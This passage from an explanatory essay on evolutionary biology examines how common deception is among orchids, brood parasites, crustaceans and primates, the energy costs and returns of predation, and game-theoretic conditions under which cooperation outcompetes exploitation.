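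Brian Skyrms, another philosopher, avoids this result by measuring the information that a signal *m* carries about each possible state *q* as log₂(P(*q*|*m*)/P(*q*)). In the example, the flash carries log₂(0.80/0.08), or about 3.3 bits, in favour of a mate that isn't there. Skyrms calls a signal misinformation if it makes a false state more probable, and deception if animals also send it systematically, to their own benefit and the receiver's harm. Without those extra conditions, the test would count a monkey as deceptive for using one alarm call for both eagles and snakes, because calling at an eagle also makes a snake seem more likely, even though the monkey is doing its best with the calls it has. Birch instead calls a signal deceptive if the receiver responds to it only because the same response benefits the receiver in some other situation, which includes the firefly's flash and excludes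 the monkey's call.

In the example, 20% of flashes are false. A biologist could also report that 50% of the genera deceive, since one of the two does. These two kinds of figure are easy to confuse, and most available counts are of species.

### Flowers that offer nothing

The best numbers on deception come from orchids, because botanists can check whether a flower contains anything for its visitors. Ackerman and colleagues collected data from 1,211 publications on 2,921 species, about a tenth of the family. Of those with a recorded means of attracting pollinators, 1,112 species (54%) offer a reward such as nectar, and 951 (46%) use deceit. Among the deceptive species, 60% appear to offer food. Another 38% imitate a female insect by scent, shape or touch, and males court the flower or try to mate with it. Only 11 reports describe orchids that imitate a place to lay eggs, such as dung or a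 mushroom.

The 46% is higher than earlier estimates, which ranged from 25% to 36%. *Deceptive Cypripedium calceolus shares more floral scent compounds with co-flowering rewarding species* (Etl, Etl and colleagues, 2025) still puts the share at about a third. The 46% is probably too high, because the data cover orchids unevenly. Botanists have data on 51% of Europe's orchid species but only 8% of those in South America and Mexico, and Europe is one of two regions where sexual deception is the most common strategy on record. Orchids that grow on other plants, which mostly offer rewards, make up about 72% of the family but only half of the database.

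The deceptive share also depends on what counts as a species. Bee orchids and their relatives, the genus *Ophrys*, make up 55% of the sexually deceptive species with known pollinators. Some botanists divide *Ophrys* into 353 species and others into ten. If Ackerman and colleagues had counted ten, the deceptive share would have been about 41%. About 19% of orchids are in neither group because they pollinate themselves and need no visitors. If they are included in the original count, deceivers make up about 37% of species.

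Other considerations suggest a higher figure. Pollinators have been recorded for only ten of the 1,158 species of *Lepanthes*, a genus from the American tropics. All ten trick male fungus gnats into trying to mate with the flower, and most of the other species have the flower part that makes this work. Ackerman and colleagues also counted any trace of nectar as a reward, although a trace may be worthless to a large bee and only keep it moving from flower to flower.

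Deception is much less common among flowering plants as a whole than among orchids. *When it pays to cheat* (2017) gives about 7,500 species that falsely advertise food, of which about 6,500 are orchids. *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)* (2024) puts 87% of deceptive species among the orchids, with the rest scattered across many families. The 6,500 may be out of date, because it is a third of the 19,616 orchid species that botanists had described four decades ago, and the family now has 30,543. If a third to 46% of these deceive, there are 10,000 to 14,000 deceptive orchid species. There are at least 300,000 species of flowering plants, so deceivers probably make up 2% to 5% of them.

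The share of visits that go unrewarded may be lower than the share of species that deceive. Ackerman and colleagues cite average pollination rates of 37.1% for orchids with rewards and 20.7% for those without. If both kinds had equal numbers of flowers per species, deceptive orchids would account for about 32% of orchid pollinations, though they make up 46% of species. Bees also visit many flowers that aren't orchids. Etl and colleagues studied the lady's slipper, a deceptive orchid, at a site in the Bavarian Alps where it is unusually abundant. Within 10 metres of the orchids, they found eight rewarding species that attract some of the same insects. The lady's slipper shares at least one scent compound with each of the six neighbours that had a detectable scent, and some of its other compounds are known bee pheromones. Nobody counted how many flowers of each species the bees visited.

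### Mimics, cuckoos and lures

There are few good figures on how common harmless animals that look like dangerous ones are. Biologists usually expect these mimics to be less common than the animals they resemble, because predators learn to avoid a pattern only if it often comes with a sting or a bad taste. This is only a tendency, however, and in parts of northern Europe hoverflies with the colours of wasps can outnumber the wasps.

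Some lists of deceptive mimics also include honest species. *When honesty and cheating pay off* (Számadó, 2017) gives both Batesian and Müllerian mimicry as examples of deception between species. Batesian mimics are harmless, but Müllerian mimics are all distasteful or dangerous, so their shared warning pattern gives birds accurate information. Counting both kinds as deceptive overstates how common deception is.

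Brood parasites, birds such as the cuckoo that lay their eggs in other birds' nests, are easier to count. *Quintuple parasitism of a great reed warbler nest by common cuckoos* (2021) gives a count of 102 species that always breed this way, about 1% of all bird species. According to *Genomic resources for comparative analyses of obligate avian brood parasitism* (2025), the habit evolved seven times independently. As with orchids, it is concentrated in a few groups. *Host Exploitation by Cuckoos in China* (2025) reports that nearly 60 of the 144 species in the cuckoo family are brood parasites.

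Brood parasites make up only 1% of bird species, but they use nearly 17% of bird species as hosts, according to *Ecological uncertainty favours the diversification of host use in avian brood parasites* (2020). These percentages don't measure how often a host's nest is parasitized, and parasitism can be a minor threat to broods in one place and the main threat in another. In Britain, cuckoos usually lay in only a few of every hundred nests of their main hosts, but in parts of Hungary they have parasitized more than half the nests of great reed warblers.

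For lures, there isn't even a list of species from which to calculate a rate. Anglerfish make up about 1% of fish species, and most of the 300 or more anglerfish species have a lure. Artiga and Paternotte describe a cichlid from Lake Malawi that has no special organ for luring. It plays dead and attacks the small scavengers that come to feed on it. Biologists can identify such a fish as a deceiver only by watching it for long enough, because a museum specimen wouldn't show the behavior.

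### Bluffing within a species

Biologists accepted deception between species long before they accepted it within one. According to a news release from the University of Rochester, most thought bluffing within a species should be rare or impossible, because animals would learn to ignore threats that were often empty. The release describes work by Eldridge Adams, who watched hundreds of confrontations between mantis shrimps in Panama.

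Mantis shrimps are crustaceans that live in holes and defend them with club-like limbs that can smash shells. For four to ten days after a moult, their new armour is soft and they can't hurt a hard-shelled rival. Mykietiak (2010), in *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*, summarizes a 1983 experiment in which Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell put a hard-shelled intruder into an arena where another shrimp already occupied a hole. Newly moulted residents leaned out and spread their clubs in 15 of 17 trials. Hard-shelled residents did so in only 4 of 19, because they tended to attack instead. If the intruder called the bluff, the newly moulted resident always fled.

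A soft mantis shrimp therefore almost always bluffs. The share of threats that are bluffs depends on how many residents are soft at any one time. The table combines the experiment's two rates, 88% and 21%, with invented shares of soft residents.

| Residents that are newly moulted | Threat displays that are bluffs |
|---|---|
| 2% | 8% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 51% |

Bluffs become the majority once about one resident in five is soft. That seems unlikely for most of the year if the soft period lasts only days, but it could happen if many animals moulted together. The experiment also used few animals, and the intruders were always hard-shelled, so the rates may differ in the wild.

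Fiddler crabs bluff for much longer. A male has one huge claw, which he waves at females and uses to threaten and fight other males. If he loses it, he can grow another, and in some species the new claw is about as large but has less muscle. *Fiddler Crabs Use Dishonesty to Deter Rivals*, on a 2008 study by Simon Lailvaux, Leeann Reaney and Patricia Backwell, reports that males with these weaker claws made up about 7% of the population studied. Graham reports that in some populations the figure is as high as 40%. The University of Queensland (2012) reported that more males bluff where they are less likely to be caught, so there may be no typical rate.

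The weak regrown claws fool rivals only some of the time. *Fighting with an unreliable weapon* found that in *Uca lactea*, males with regrown claws defeated males with original ones in 41.7% of cases. But males with original claws sometimes kept fighting opponents with longer claws, and beat 42.9% of the males whose regrown claws were longer than their own.

A weak claw also isn't necessarily a false signal. Graham studied six species of crayfish and found that claw size was an unreliable guide to strength in all of them. Some earlier researchers had called other crayfish dishonest on that kind of evidence alone. But when Graham staged contests, none of the six species showed any sign that large, weak claws worked as bluffs. The 7% and 40% are therefore shares of male fiddler crabs that are equipped to bluff. The share of threats that are false could be lower if these males avoid confrontations,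 or higher if, like the soft mantis shrimps, they threaten more often than strong males do.

Some animals pass as the opposite sex. Számadó's examples include some male bluegill sunfish and red-sided garter snakes. In the ruff, a wading bird, about 1% of males look like females all their lives and slip into other males' courts to mate. Among damselflies, the mimics are often females with male colours, which may spare them unwanted attention. This deception can be very rare in one species and common in a related one.

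Other animals change the signal itself. Larger male green frogs usually croak more deeply, and males use deep croaks to scare off rivals. Some small males lower their voices to sound bigger. Zimmer (2006) reports in the New York Times that most of the croaks are honest, but gives no figure.

### Primates and brain size

In primates, researchers have concentrated on tactical deception, in which an animal uses normal behaviour in an unusual context so that another animal misreads it. For example, a young baboon might scream as if an adult had attacked it, so that its mother chases the adult away from food. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten asked primatologists to send in examples they had seen, and their 1990 database had 253 records.

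Byrne and Nadia Corp later compared the number of records for each species with how much researchers had studied it. Species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, had higher rates of recorded deception. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect. If the rates are accurate, primates that are better at learning also face more deception from their own kind, which fits poorly with premise 5.

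However, the records are anecdotes, and observers may be quicker to see deception in a chimpanzee than in a lemur. Observers also reported only behavior that struck them as odd, so there is no matching total of primate signals from which to calculate a rate of deception. The 253 records are few compared with the many thousands of hours that primatologists had spent in the field, which could mean that tactical deception is rare or that observers missed most of it.

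### Rare or widespread?

Expert opinion has changed more than once on how common deception is. According to Searcy and Nowicki, early students of animal behaviour often treated communication as a cooperative exchange of reliable information. In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs replied that signals evolve to manipulate others, and that if animals share any information, it is "likely to be false". Later biologists settled on the view that signals are "honest on average", meaning that receivers do better by paying attention to them than by ignoring them. This is a weaker claim than it sounds, because an animal can benefit from heeding an alarm that is usually false if fleeing takes little effort and ignoring a real threat is deadly.

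The best-known statement that deception is rare comes from Mökkönen and Lindstedt (2016), in *The evolutionary ecology of deception*. They conclude that deceptive tactics "usually succeed by being rare", broadly because victims stop responding to a signal that is false too often. They add that the degree of deception can vary with the environment, and that deception is more likely to evolve when, for example, the victim's perception is limited or the two parties have unequal power. Their review explains when deception works but doesn't measure how common it is. The same tactic can be rare relative to the honest signal it copies in one place and common in another, as with cuckoo eggs, which are rare among host eggs in Britain but common in Hungary.

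Other biologists stress how common deception is. Kern Reeve told Zimmer that it "is popping up with a surprising frequency", and Robert Trivers has argued that it occurs at every level of life, from genes to societies. Artiga and Paternotte call it ubiquitous. Reeve was surprised partly because earlier theories had explained honesty so well that they left little room for lying. The steady discovery of new deceivers shows that many species deceive, but not how often any one of them does so or how often its victims meet it.

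The two views are compatible. Deception has evolved in plants, insects, crustaceans, fish, frogs, birds and primates, and in some groups, such as orchids and cuckoos, a third or more of the species may depend on it. Yet where biologists have numbers for a whole population, as with ruffs and fiddler crabs, deceivers are usually a minority, and false signals are probably a minority of signals too. Premise 1 is therefore better supported here than it was for deaths, as long as we exclude camouflage and count signals. But signals are so frequent that an animal can be deceived often even if few of them are false. If it acts on ten signals a day and 5% are false, it has a 40% chance each day of acting on at least one false signal. A bee deceived by an empty orchid wastes a visit, but a *Photinus* male may not survive the first false signal he acts on.

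## Does predation waste energy that cooperation would save?

Predation certainly loses energy, because a lion that eats an antelope turns only a small part of the antelope's body into its own. These losses are the basis of premise 2, that exploitation takes a lot of the exploiter's energy, and premise 3, that cooperation yields more for the same energy. Both premises could be true even though predators cause most of the explained deaths among tagged land vertebrates, but then predation should be a disadvantage that selection is slowly removing. Whether it is depends on how large the losses are and who bears them.

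### Where the energy goes

Ecologists arrange a food web in feeding levels. Plants and algae, which capture energy from sunlight, form the first level, the animals that eat them form the second, and predators form the third and higher. A level's production is all the new tissue its members build in a given time, including their offspring. Transfer efficiency is the share of one level's production that becomes production at the next level.

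Textbooks usually put the share of energy that passes from one level of a food chain to the next at 10%. At that rate, 10,000 units of plant production support 1,000 units of herbivores, 100 units of predators and 10 units of predators that eat other predators. Large predators are few mainly because little energy reaches their level and each of them needs a lot of food. A single lion therefore depends on the plants of a very large area.

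Eddy, Bernhardt and colleagues (2020), in *Energy flow through marine ecosystems*, traced the 10% figure to early models and collected newer estimates from models of ocean food webs. The table covers the step from herbivores to their predators and the next step up.

| Ocean region | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polar and subpolar | 3.5% | 12.0% | 25.5% |
| Temperate | 1.9% | 9.6% | 34.4% |
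| Tropical and subtropical | 0.8% | 8.6% | 52.0% |
| Upwelling (nutrient-rich deep water rises) | 0.3% | 8.0% | 27.1% |

The averages all lie near 10%, but modellers often have 10% in mind when they choose the parameters of such models, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Eddy and colleagues could not tell how much of the spread is real and how much is measurement error. Estimates based on production in temperate northern seas vary less. They range from 11% to 17% for the step from drifting algae to the animals that graze on them, and from 7% to 12% for the step from those grazers to fish. Efficiency may also fall towards the top of the food chain. For open-water fisheries, *An analytical solution to ecosystem-based FMSY using trophic transfer efficiency* gives 11.1% for small fish that eat zooplankton (tiny drifting animals), 8.5% for the fish that eat those and 7.6% for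 top predators such as sharks.

Modest differences in transfer efficiency matter because they multiply along a food chain. After three transfers, 10,000 units of energy shrink to 1.25 at 5% efficiency and to 80 at 20%.

Most of the missing 90% has little to do with chasing or fighting. Some of a level's production never reaches a predator, because organisms die of other causes and decay. Predators fail to digest part of what they eat, and they use most of the rest to stay alive and move about. The remainder becomes growth and offspring. Any animal that lives on the production of other organisms, cooperative or not, loses roughly this much, so the 90% can't be counted in premise 3 as energy that cooperation would save.

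Low transfer efficiency can be a sign of too little predation. Along China's Pearl River, *Spatial Variation in Food Web Structures, Energy Flows, and System Attributes* reports an efficiency of about 11% in the estuary and less than 1% in the industrial zone. Efficiency was zero at the industrial zone's fourth feeding level because predators were missing. The animals that predators would have eaten still die, and microbes use the energy in their bodies.

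How much looks wasted also depends on the substance. *Transfer efficiency of carbon, nutrients, and polyunsaturated fatty acids* found that transfer from algae to zooplankton in 30 Polish lakes averaged 6.55% for carbon, 15.82% for phosphorus and 20.90% for omega-3 fatty acids. An animal short of phosphorus may benefit from eating a lot of carbon it can't use.

### Few predators, many deaths

Energy losses along the food chain keep predators scarce, but predation can still be common. Suppose plants produce 10,000 units of energy and herbivores produce 1,000. If predators eat 500 of the herbivores' units and turn a fifth of that into their own production, they produce 100 units. This is only 1% of plant production, even though predators eat half of what herbivores produce.

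A fish could plausibly turn a fifth of its food into new tissue. Warm-blooded predators turn only a few percent into tissue because they spend far more of their food on body heat. If the predators in the example converted only 2%, they would still eat the same 500 units, so the herbivores would be no safer, but predator production would fall to 10 units, or 0.1% of what the plants produce. A given amount of killing supports fewer predators when they are less efficient. Energy losses therefore explain why the savanna has many antelope and few lions, but they give no reason to expect that predators kill few antelope.

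Predators also become scarcer relative to their prey where prey are abundant. Hatton, McCann and colleagues, in *The predator-prey power law*, brought together data on 2,260 communities of large mammals, invertebrates, plants and plankton. Where the data covered both predators and prey, the total mass of predators, or their biomass, rose roughly as the 3/4 power of prey biomass. For large carnivores in African reserves, the fitted equation is

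*C* = 0.094 × *B*^0.73

where *C* is the biomass of predators and *B* that of prey, both in kilograms per square kilometre. A reserve with 1,000 kg of prey per square kilometre should have about 15 kg of predators, and one with 10,000 kg should have about 78 kg. Ten times as much prey supports little more than five times as many predators.

Hatton and colleagues found that, across many kinds of community, production also rises as roughly the 3/4 power of biomass, apparently because crowded organisms reproduce more slowly. A herd ten times as large bears fewer than ten times as many calves, and in the long run predators can take only as much as the herd replaces. This is a different explanation from the one a defender of premise 1 might give, that predators hunt crowded prey less intensely.

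Hatton and colleagues put this into a simple model. Prey biomass stays constant when predators eat exactly as much as the prey produce, *P*. Predator biomass, *C*, stays constant when growth from this food balances deaths, which gives *C* = *gP*/*m*, where *g* is the share of food that predators turn into tissue and *m* is their death rate. In this model, predators eat all prey production, even in the reserves with the fewest predators per antelope. Antelope there live longer on average, but a predator still eventually kills them. Real antelope also die of drought and disease, so the model can't be used to estimate the share that predators kill, but it does show that a low ratio of predators to prey is compatible with heavy predation.

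*Consistent predator-prey biomass scaling in complex food webs* (2022) later covered 141 food webs from streams, rock pools and forest soils, and found a similar pattern both within and between webs. Within a web the average exponent was 0.71, so predators with twice as much prey had about 64% more biomass. Between webs it was 0.66. For forest soils alone, the exponent between webs was so uncertain (0.26 to 1.09) that predator biomass there could rise in direct proportion to prey biomass. Hatton and colleagues also found that fish that eat other fish don't fit the rule well, and no accepted theory explains why the exponent should be so close to 3/4.

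In parts of the sea, predators can outweigh their prey, because biomass (the weight alive at one time) differs from production (the weight added over a year). Suppose 10 kg of plankton replaces itself 50 times a year, producing 500 kg. At a transfer efficiency of 10%, fish can produce 50 kg a year from it. If the fish grow slowly and produce half their own weight each year, the 10 kg of plankton supports 100 kg of fish. *A unifying theory for top-heavy ecosystem structure in the ocean* notes that transfer efficiency may range from 2.5% to 40%, and higher values make it easier for predators to outweigh their prey.

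### What a hunt costs and returns

Premise 2 concerns the individual predator. Hunting yields a net gain if the chance of success times the energy in the prey exceeds the energy spent on the hunt. Suppose one hunt in five succeeds, each catch provides 100 units of energy and each hunt uses 5. The average net gain is 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15 units per hunt. If cooperating with a neighbour for the same time yielded 10 units, the predator would still do better by hunting, even though four hunts in five fail. Cooperation would be better only if the success rate fell below 15%, and hunting would still yield a net gain at any rate above 5%.

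For *Energy cost and return for hunting in African wild dogs and cheetahs* (2016), Hubel, Myatt and colleagues put collars with GPS and motion sensors on all six adults of a wild dog pack in northern Botswana and recorded 1,119 chases. They counted a chase as a kill if the dog stayed within 50 metres of where the chase ended for at least five minutes. They estimated the energy used in each hunt from the distance the dog covered, with a much higher rate for fast running, and did the same for five cheetahs in the area.

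| | Lone wild dog | Lone cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Chases that end in a kill | 15.5% | 26% |
| Energy spent on hunting per kill | 1.96 MJ | 1.89 MJ |
| Energy eaten per kill | 21 MJ | 42 MJ |
| Energy eaten per unit spent | 11 | 22 |

A dog uses about 0.30 megajoules (MJ) per hunt, where 1 MJ is about 240 food calories. It would recover the energy it uses for hunting even if only one chase in 70 succeeded. Both predators fail most of the time and still gain many times the energy they use.

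These figures make hunting look somewhat more efficient than it is. Hubel and colleagues didn't weigh the prey but assumed a 40 kg impala, and the energy eaten includes whatever the animal fails to digest. *Advances in biologging can identify nuanced energetic costs and gains in predators* describes predation as typically energy-intensive, and adds that a predator's food must also cover failed hunts, stolen kills, resting, growth and reproduction. By Hubel and colleagues' figures, a wild dog uses 5.84 MJ a day at rest, about 0.73 MJ on hunting and 0.77 MJ on other travel. Hunting is then only a tenth of the total, and a wild dog that lived by mutual aid would still need the other nine tenths.

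An earlier estimate was much less favourable. Gorman and colleagues found that wild dogs in another pack used 15.3 MJ a day, about twice the total from the newer figures. They attributed all energy use above resting to hunting, and calculated that dogs that had a quarter of their kills stolen would have to hunt for more than 12 hours a day. Hubel and colleagues, whose own pack made short chases in woodland, argue that this overstates the energy used in hunting, partly because dogs also travel for other reasons. But even in the earlier estimate, dogs gained 4.43 MJ per hour of hunting and used 3.14. Both estimates therefore give wild dogs an energy surplus, though its size is uncertain.

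*Flexible energetics of cheetah hunting strategies provide resistance against kleptoparasitism* (Scantlebury, Mills and colleagues, 2014) reports direct measurements of daily energy use in cheetahs. The researchers gave 14 cheetahs water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body in water, while the oxygen leaves in both water and carbon dioxide, so the difference between their rates of loss shows how much carbon dioxide the animal breathes out and therefore how much energy it uses. Kalahari cheetahs used 8.84 MJ a day, 42% of it on movement, which took up only 12% of the day.

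Sprinting accounted for little of a cheetah's daily energy use. A cheetah's muscles can produce up to 120 watts per kilogram in a chase, but the average chase lasted only 38 seconds. At full power throughout, a 40 kg cheetah would use about 0.18 MJ per chase, or 2% of its daily energy, and the researchers could not detect the effect of chases in their data. Daily energy use rose with the distance travelled, although distance explained only about a tenth of the day-to-day variation.

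Pumas seem to use energy in a similar way. *Study of mountain lion energetics shows the power of the pounce* (2014) describes how Terrie Williams and colleagues trained three captive pumas to use a treadmill, measured their oxygen use and then put collars on wild ones. Pumas lack the stamina for long chases. They save energy by waiting or stalking, then put a lot into one short pounce, which is larger for a full-grown buck than for a fawn. Finding prey takes more energy than catching it. Rosen's *Looking for, not catching, prey drains big cats’ energy* reports that pumas used more than twice as much energy on the search as scientists had predicted. Cooperation wouldn't necessarily save that energy, since animals that gather fruit or nectar also have to look for their food.

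The energy balance of predation depends on body size. Carbone, Teacher and Rowcliffe (2007), in *The Costs of Carnivory*, modelled the daily energy budgets of mammals that eat meat. Small carnivores live on insects and small prey such as mice, which they can find at walking pace. The model predicts that a carnivore above about 14.5 kg gains more by hunting large animals, although its daily energy use jumps by a factor of about 2.3. In the model, this switch would raise a 25 kg carnivore's use from about 6.3 to 14.3 MJ a day. Data from 14 species fit a jump of this kind better than a smooth rise, but Carbone and colleagues had tuned the model's running speed to match wild dogs and wolves, so those two species do not test it independently.

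Premise 2 is correct that hunting large prey takes a lot of energy. It is wrong if it means that hunting therefore fails, because carnivores evolved to hunt large prey where doing so gave them more net energy. Energy does limit how large carnivores can get, however. Carbone and colleagues predict that no land mammal heavier than about 1,100 kg could live by hunting, and the largest known carnivores, living or extinct, come close to that weight. Lions spend more than 90% of their time inactive. The largest predators need so much prey that a small drop in supply can leave them using more energy than they take in, which may help explain why they have died out more often than smaller ones.

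Some predators also have their kills stolen. Scantlebury and colleagues saw lions and brown hyenas take four of 43 cheetah kills. If thieves took a quarter of all kills, a cheetah would need to move for an extra 1.1 hours a day and would need 12% more energy, which it could probably manage. If they took half, it would have to move for 9.2 hours a day in total. Theft can therefore make predation unprofitable, but the rates biologists have recorded for cheetahs, 9% to 14%, are far too low to do so.

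### Who bears the loss

A predator's profit doesn't include the prey's losses. In the invented hunt, the prey loses a body worth 100 units one time in five, or an average of 20 units per hunt. Suppose it also spends 4 units on each attempt to escape, and that cooperation would have brought each side 10 units.

| | Predator | Other animal | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator hunts | +15 | −24 | −9 |
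| Predator cooperates | +10 | +10 | +20 |

Hunting leaves the two animals together 29 units worse off than cooperation would. Premise 3 is therefore true in this example, and predation is as wasteful as the energy argument claims. But selection among predators still favours hunting, because a predator gains 15 units by hunting and 10 by cooperating. Natural selection does not act on the two animals' combined total. Dawkins's forest of wastefully tall trees is a similar case.

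Escaping a predator does take a lot of energy. Bryce, Wilmers and Williams (2017), in *Energetics and evasion dynamics of large predators and prey*, put collars on two wild pumas and on the hounds that chased them. A puma used about as much energy in one minute of fleeing as in five minutes of active hunting. Two pumas are too few for a precise figure, but it is not surprising that fleeing took more energy per minute. Counting only energy also understates what prey lose when they fail to escape, since an antelope that is killed can have no more calves.

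The prey's loss does affect selection among the prey, favouring antelope that run faster or watch more carefully. These defences can lower the predator's success rate, and in the example the predator would do better to cooperate once that rate fell below 15%. But defences also use energy, so the two sides may waste more and more of it before cooperation becomes the better choice, if it ever does.

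The table also favors premise 3 by giving the predator a cooperative alternative. Two lions that help each other do not create food. A lion that gave up hunting would need to eat plants, which is also exploitation, and its teeth and gut are badly suited to grass. For most animals, cooperation is a way to find food, share it or avoid being eaten, and only sometimes a substitute for eating others.

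Among wild dogs, cooperation increases the energy return from predation. Hubel and colleagues calculated that a lone dog eats 11 times the energy it spends on a kill, while a large pack can eat up to 73 times the energy it spends. Their model assumes that each dog chases prey on its own, so the improvement comes from sharing. A lone dog fills its stomach and leaves most of the impala, while a pack finishes it. Cooperation is highly efficient here, as Kropotkin would have expected.

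### Speed against efficiency

Premises 2 and 3 assume that selection favours organisms that use energy sparingly. In 1922 Alfred Lotka, who also modelled predator-prey cycles, argued that selection instead favours organisms that capture and use energy faster, as long as some available energy remains unused. The ecologist Howard Odum later developed this into the maximum power principle. Power is energy per unit of time, and the most efficient process often doesn't produce the most power.

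When a battery runs a device, for example, some of the energy always heats the battery itself, and a share *e* reaches the device. The power the device receives is proportional to *e*(1 − *e*), which is greatest when *e* is one half. A device that receives 90% of the energy gets only 36% of the greatest possible power, because the current is small.

Yeast faces a similar trade-off. Many yeasts ferment sugar into alcohol even when they have enough oxygen to burn it completely. Fermentation extracts much less energy from each molecule, but it can be very fast. When several strains share a drop of juice, a cell that burns sugar completely leaves sugar for its fermenting neighbours, which use it to grow. The more efficient strain would do best if it had the juice to itself.

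The principle can also serve as an argument for cooperation. In a comment on the online post *power seeking minimising free energy*, mikkel fishman argued that symbiosis is the best way for competing parts of a system to reduce their energy needs, and that organisms seeking the most power will therefore "coordinate in-group and compete out-group". The wild dogs fit this description well. But the description includes competition between groups, so even if the comment is right, it gives no reason to think the pack would cooperate with impala.

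Lotka thought that using energy efficiently gives organisms an advantage where the energy supply is limited, and that they have other ways to get ahead where they can expand the supply. Many habitats are crowded enough that the supply is limited. Even there, efficiency is an advantage only if the organism or its relatives can keep the energy it saves.

The maximum power principle is doubtful as a general law. Lotka's claim was partly about the total flow of energy through living things, whereas an organism passes on its genes through its own reproduction. It is also hard to design a test that could prove the principle wrong. Its more modest use here is to question premise 2, which is justified only if there is reason to think that a wasteful organism must lose. The yeast and the large carnivores both make faster or larger gains by methods that waste energy.

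### What root fungi and mitochondria save

The best evidence for premise 3 is partnerships that do save energy on a huge scale, such as the trade between plants and their root fungi. Estimates of how much carbon plants give the fungi range from a few percent to about 20% of what they take from the air. Hawkins and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the world's plants pass carbon equal to about 13 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to these fungi each year, more than a third of annual emissions from fossil fuels.

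In return, the fungi bring phosphorus, nitrogen and sometimes water. In some plants they supply as much as 80% of the phosphorus. Phosphorus barely moves through soil, so a root soon uses up what lies next to it and has to grow further. A fungal thread can grow the same distance with much less material. If a fine root is 0.3 millimetres wide and a thread is 0.003, the thread is 100 times thinner and needs about 10,000 times less. The plant may also lose less growth than the 20% suggests, because a plant short of phosphorus often can't use all its sugar to grow.

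In soil already rich in phosphorus, a plant may gain little from its fungi and can even grow less with them than without them. The saving is also measured against a plant that grows more roots of its own, so it shows that trade can beat self-sufficiency, but comparing trade with theft needs other evidence. Several hundred plant species no longer photosynthesize and take their carbon from root fungi, so theft evidently works well enough for them.

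Mitochondria, the former bacteria that Margulis and Sagan made famous, save even more energy. A cell that ferments a molecule of glucose gets two molecules of ATP, the compound that cells use to carry energy. With oxygen and mitochondria, it gets about 30. A host that could only ferment would therefore have gained roughly fifteen times as much energy from the same food by keeping the bacteria alive, if they shared it.

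In 2010 the biochemist Nick Lane and the biologist William Martin argued that complex life was impossible without this partnership. Bacteria that respire make ATP at the membrane around the cell. If such a cell becomes ten times as long, wide and deep, it has 100 times as much membrane but 1,000 times as much volume, so each part of the cell has a tenth of the power. Mitochondria put the membrane inside the cell, and a larger cell can hold more of them. Each one keeps a few genes to control its own machinery but has lost most of the rest, which saves the energy needed to run many copies of a full bacterial genome. Lane and Martin calculated that mitochondria allowed cells to express 200,000 times as many genes.

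Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov disputed this in 2017. They found that a cell's energy use and the energy its genes require change smoothly with cell size, with no jump between bacteria and cells that have mitochondria, and that internal membranes take a lot of energy to build. Some bacteria also gain membrane surface without a partner, by folding their own membranes inward. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled relative of gut parasites, has lost its mitochondria completely and still has a nucleus and a complex cell. Respiration's advantage over fermentation is undisputed, but it is much less certain that only a partnership could have powered complex life.

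Mitochondria supply most of the energy that animals use, and animals spend some of it on hunting. A cheetah spends most of its hunting energy walking long distances to find prey. Its muscles can keep this up because their mitochondria burn fuel from the last kill.

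## When does cooperation outcompete exploitation?

In the invented hunt, selection favoured hunting even though cooperation would have yielded more in total. Premise 4, that selection favours cooperation, therefore depends on what each individual gains. Biologists usually work this out with evolutionary game theory. They assign each behaviour a fitness payoff that depends on what others do, then calculate which behaviours spread.

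### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known game about cooperation takes its name from a story about two suspects, each of whom can get a shorter sentence by betraying the other. In a simple biological version, the donation game, an animal cooperates by paying a cost *c* to give its partner a larger benefit *b*, and defects by giving nothing. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, an animal's payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
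|---|---|---|
| **Animal cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Animal defects** | 3 | 0 |

An animal gets one unit more by defecting, whatever its partner does, so defection is strictly dominant. Yet two cooperators get 2 units each, while two defectors get nothing. As in Dawkins's forest, premise 3 holds and premise 4 fails.

If 99% of a population cooperates and partners meet at random, a cooperator's average payoff is 1.97 and a defector's is 2.97. Defectors keep that one-unit lead until no cooperators are left. In the Nautilus interview *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026), the physicist Alexandre Morozov says that in simulations of a similar game, everyone defects after about 500 generations.

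*Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* describes an exception that resembles the energy argument. Cooperators can coexist with defectors if cooperators have a higher growth rate apart from what they gain in the game. But this extra growth must go only to cooperators, so energy that an animal saves through a neighbour's help doesn't count, because defectors receive that help too.

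*The Limits of Our Explanation* notes that an action that straightforwardly benefits the animal performing it needs no special explanation, even if it also helps others. A wild dog with a full stomach loses little by letting the pack finish the impala. But if the helper loses more than it gains, some further condition must hold for selection to favour helping.

### Directing help to cooperators

Cooperation can spread if cooperators receive more help than defectors do. Suppose a cooperator's partner helps with probability *p*, and a defector's partner with probability *q*. The cooperator averages *bp* − *c* and the defector *bq*, so cooperators do better when

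(*p* − *q*) × *b* > *c*

*Redefining Fitness* (2025) defines assortment, *r*, as a cooperator's chance of receiving help (*p*) minus a defector's (*q*), and argues that kinship, reciprocity, spatial structure and signals all produce it. When partners meet at random, *r* is zero and cooperation never emerges in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If help is worth *b* = 3 to the recipient and takes *c* = 1 from the helper, a cooperator's chance of receiving help must be more than 33 percentage points higher than a defector's for cooperation to win.

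Kinship can produce that difference without any animal keeping track of who helped. If a rare gene makes its carriers help their siblings, a carrier's full sibling has a one-half chance of carrying it too, while a non-carrier's sibling almost never does. Under the biologist William Hamilton's rule, helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness between helper and recipient. For full siblings, *rb* is 1.5, so helping spreads, but it is only 0.75 for half-siblings and 0.375 for cousins, so helping them at the same cost does not. *Cooperation among Microorganisms* retells J. B. S. Haldane's remark that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which he would break even.

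Full sisters among ants, bees and wasps share three quarters of their genes, which may help explain why workers raise sisters instead of having daughters. But a worker shares only a quarter of her genes with her brothers, and termites evolved sterile workers without this pattern of inheritance.

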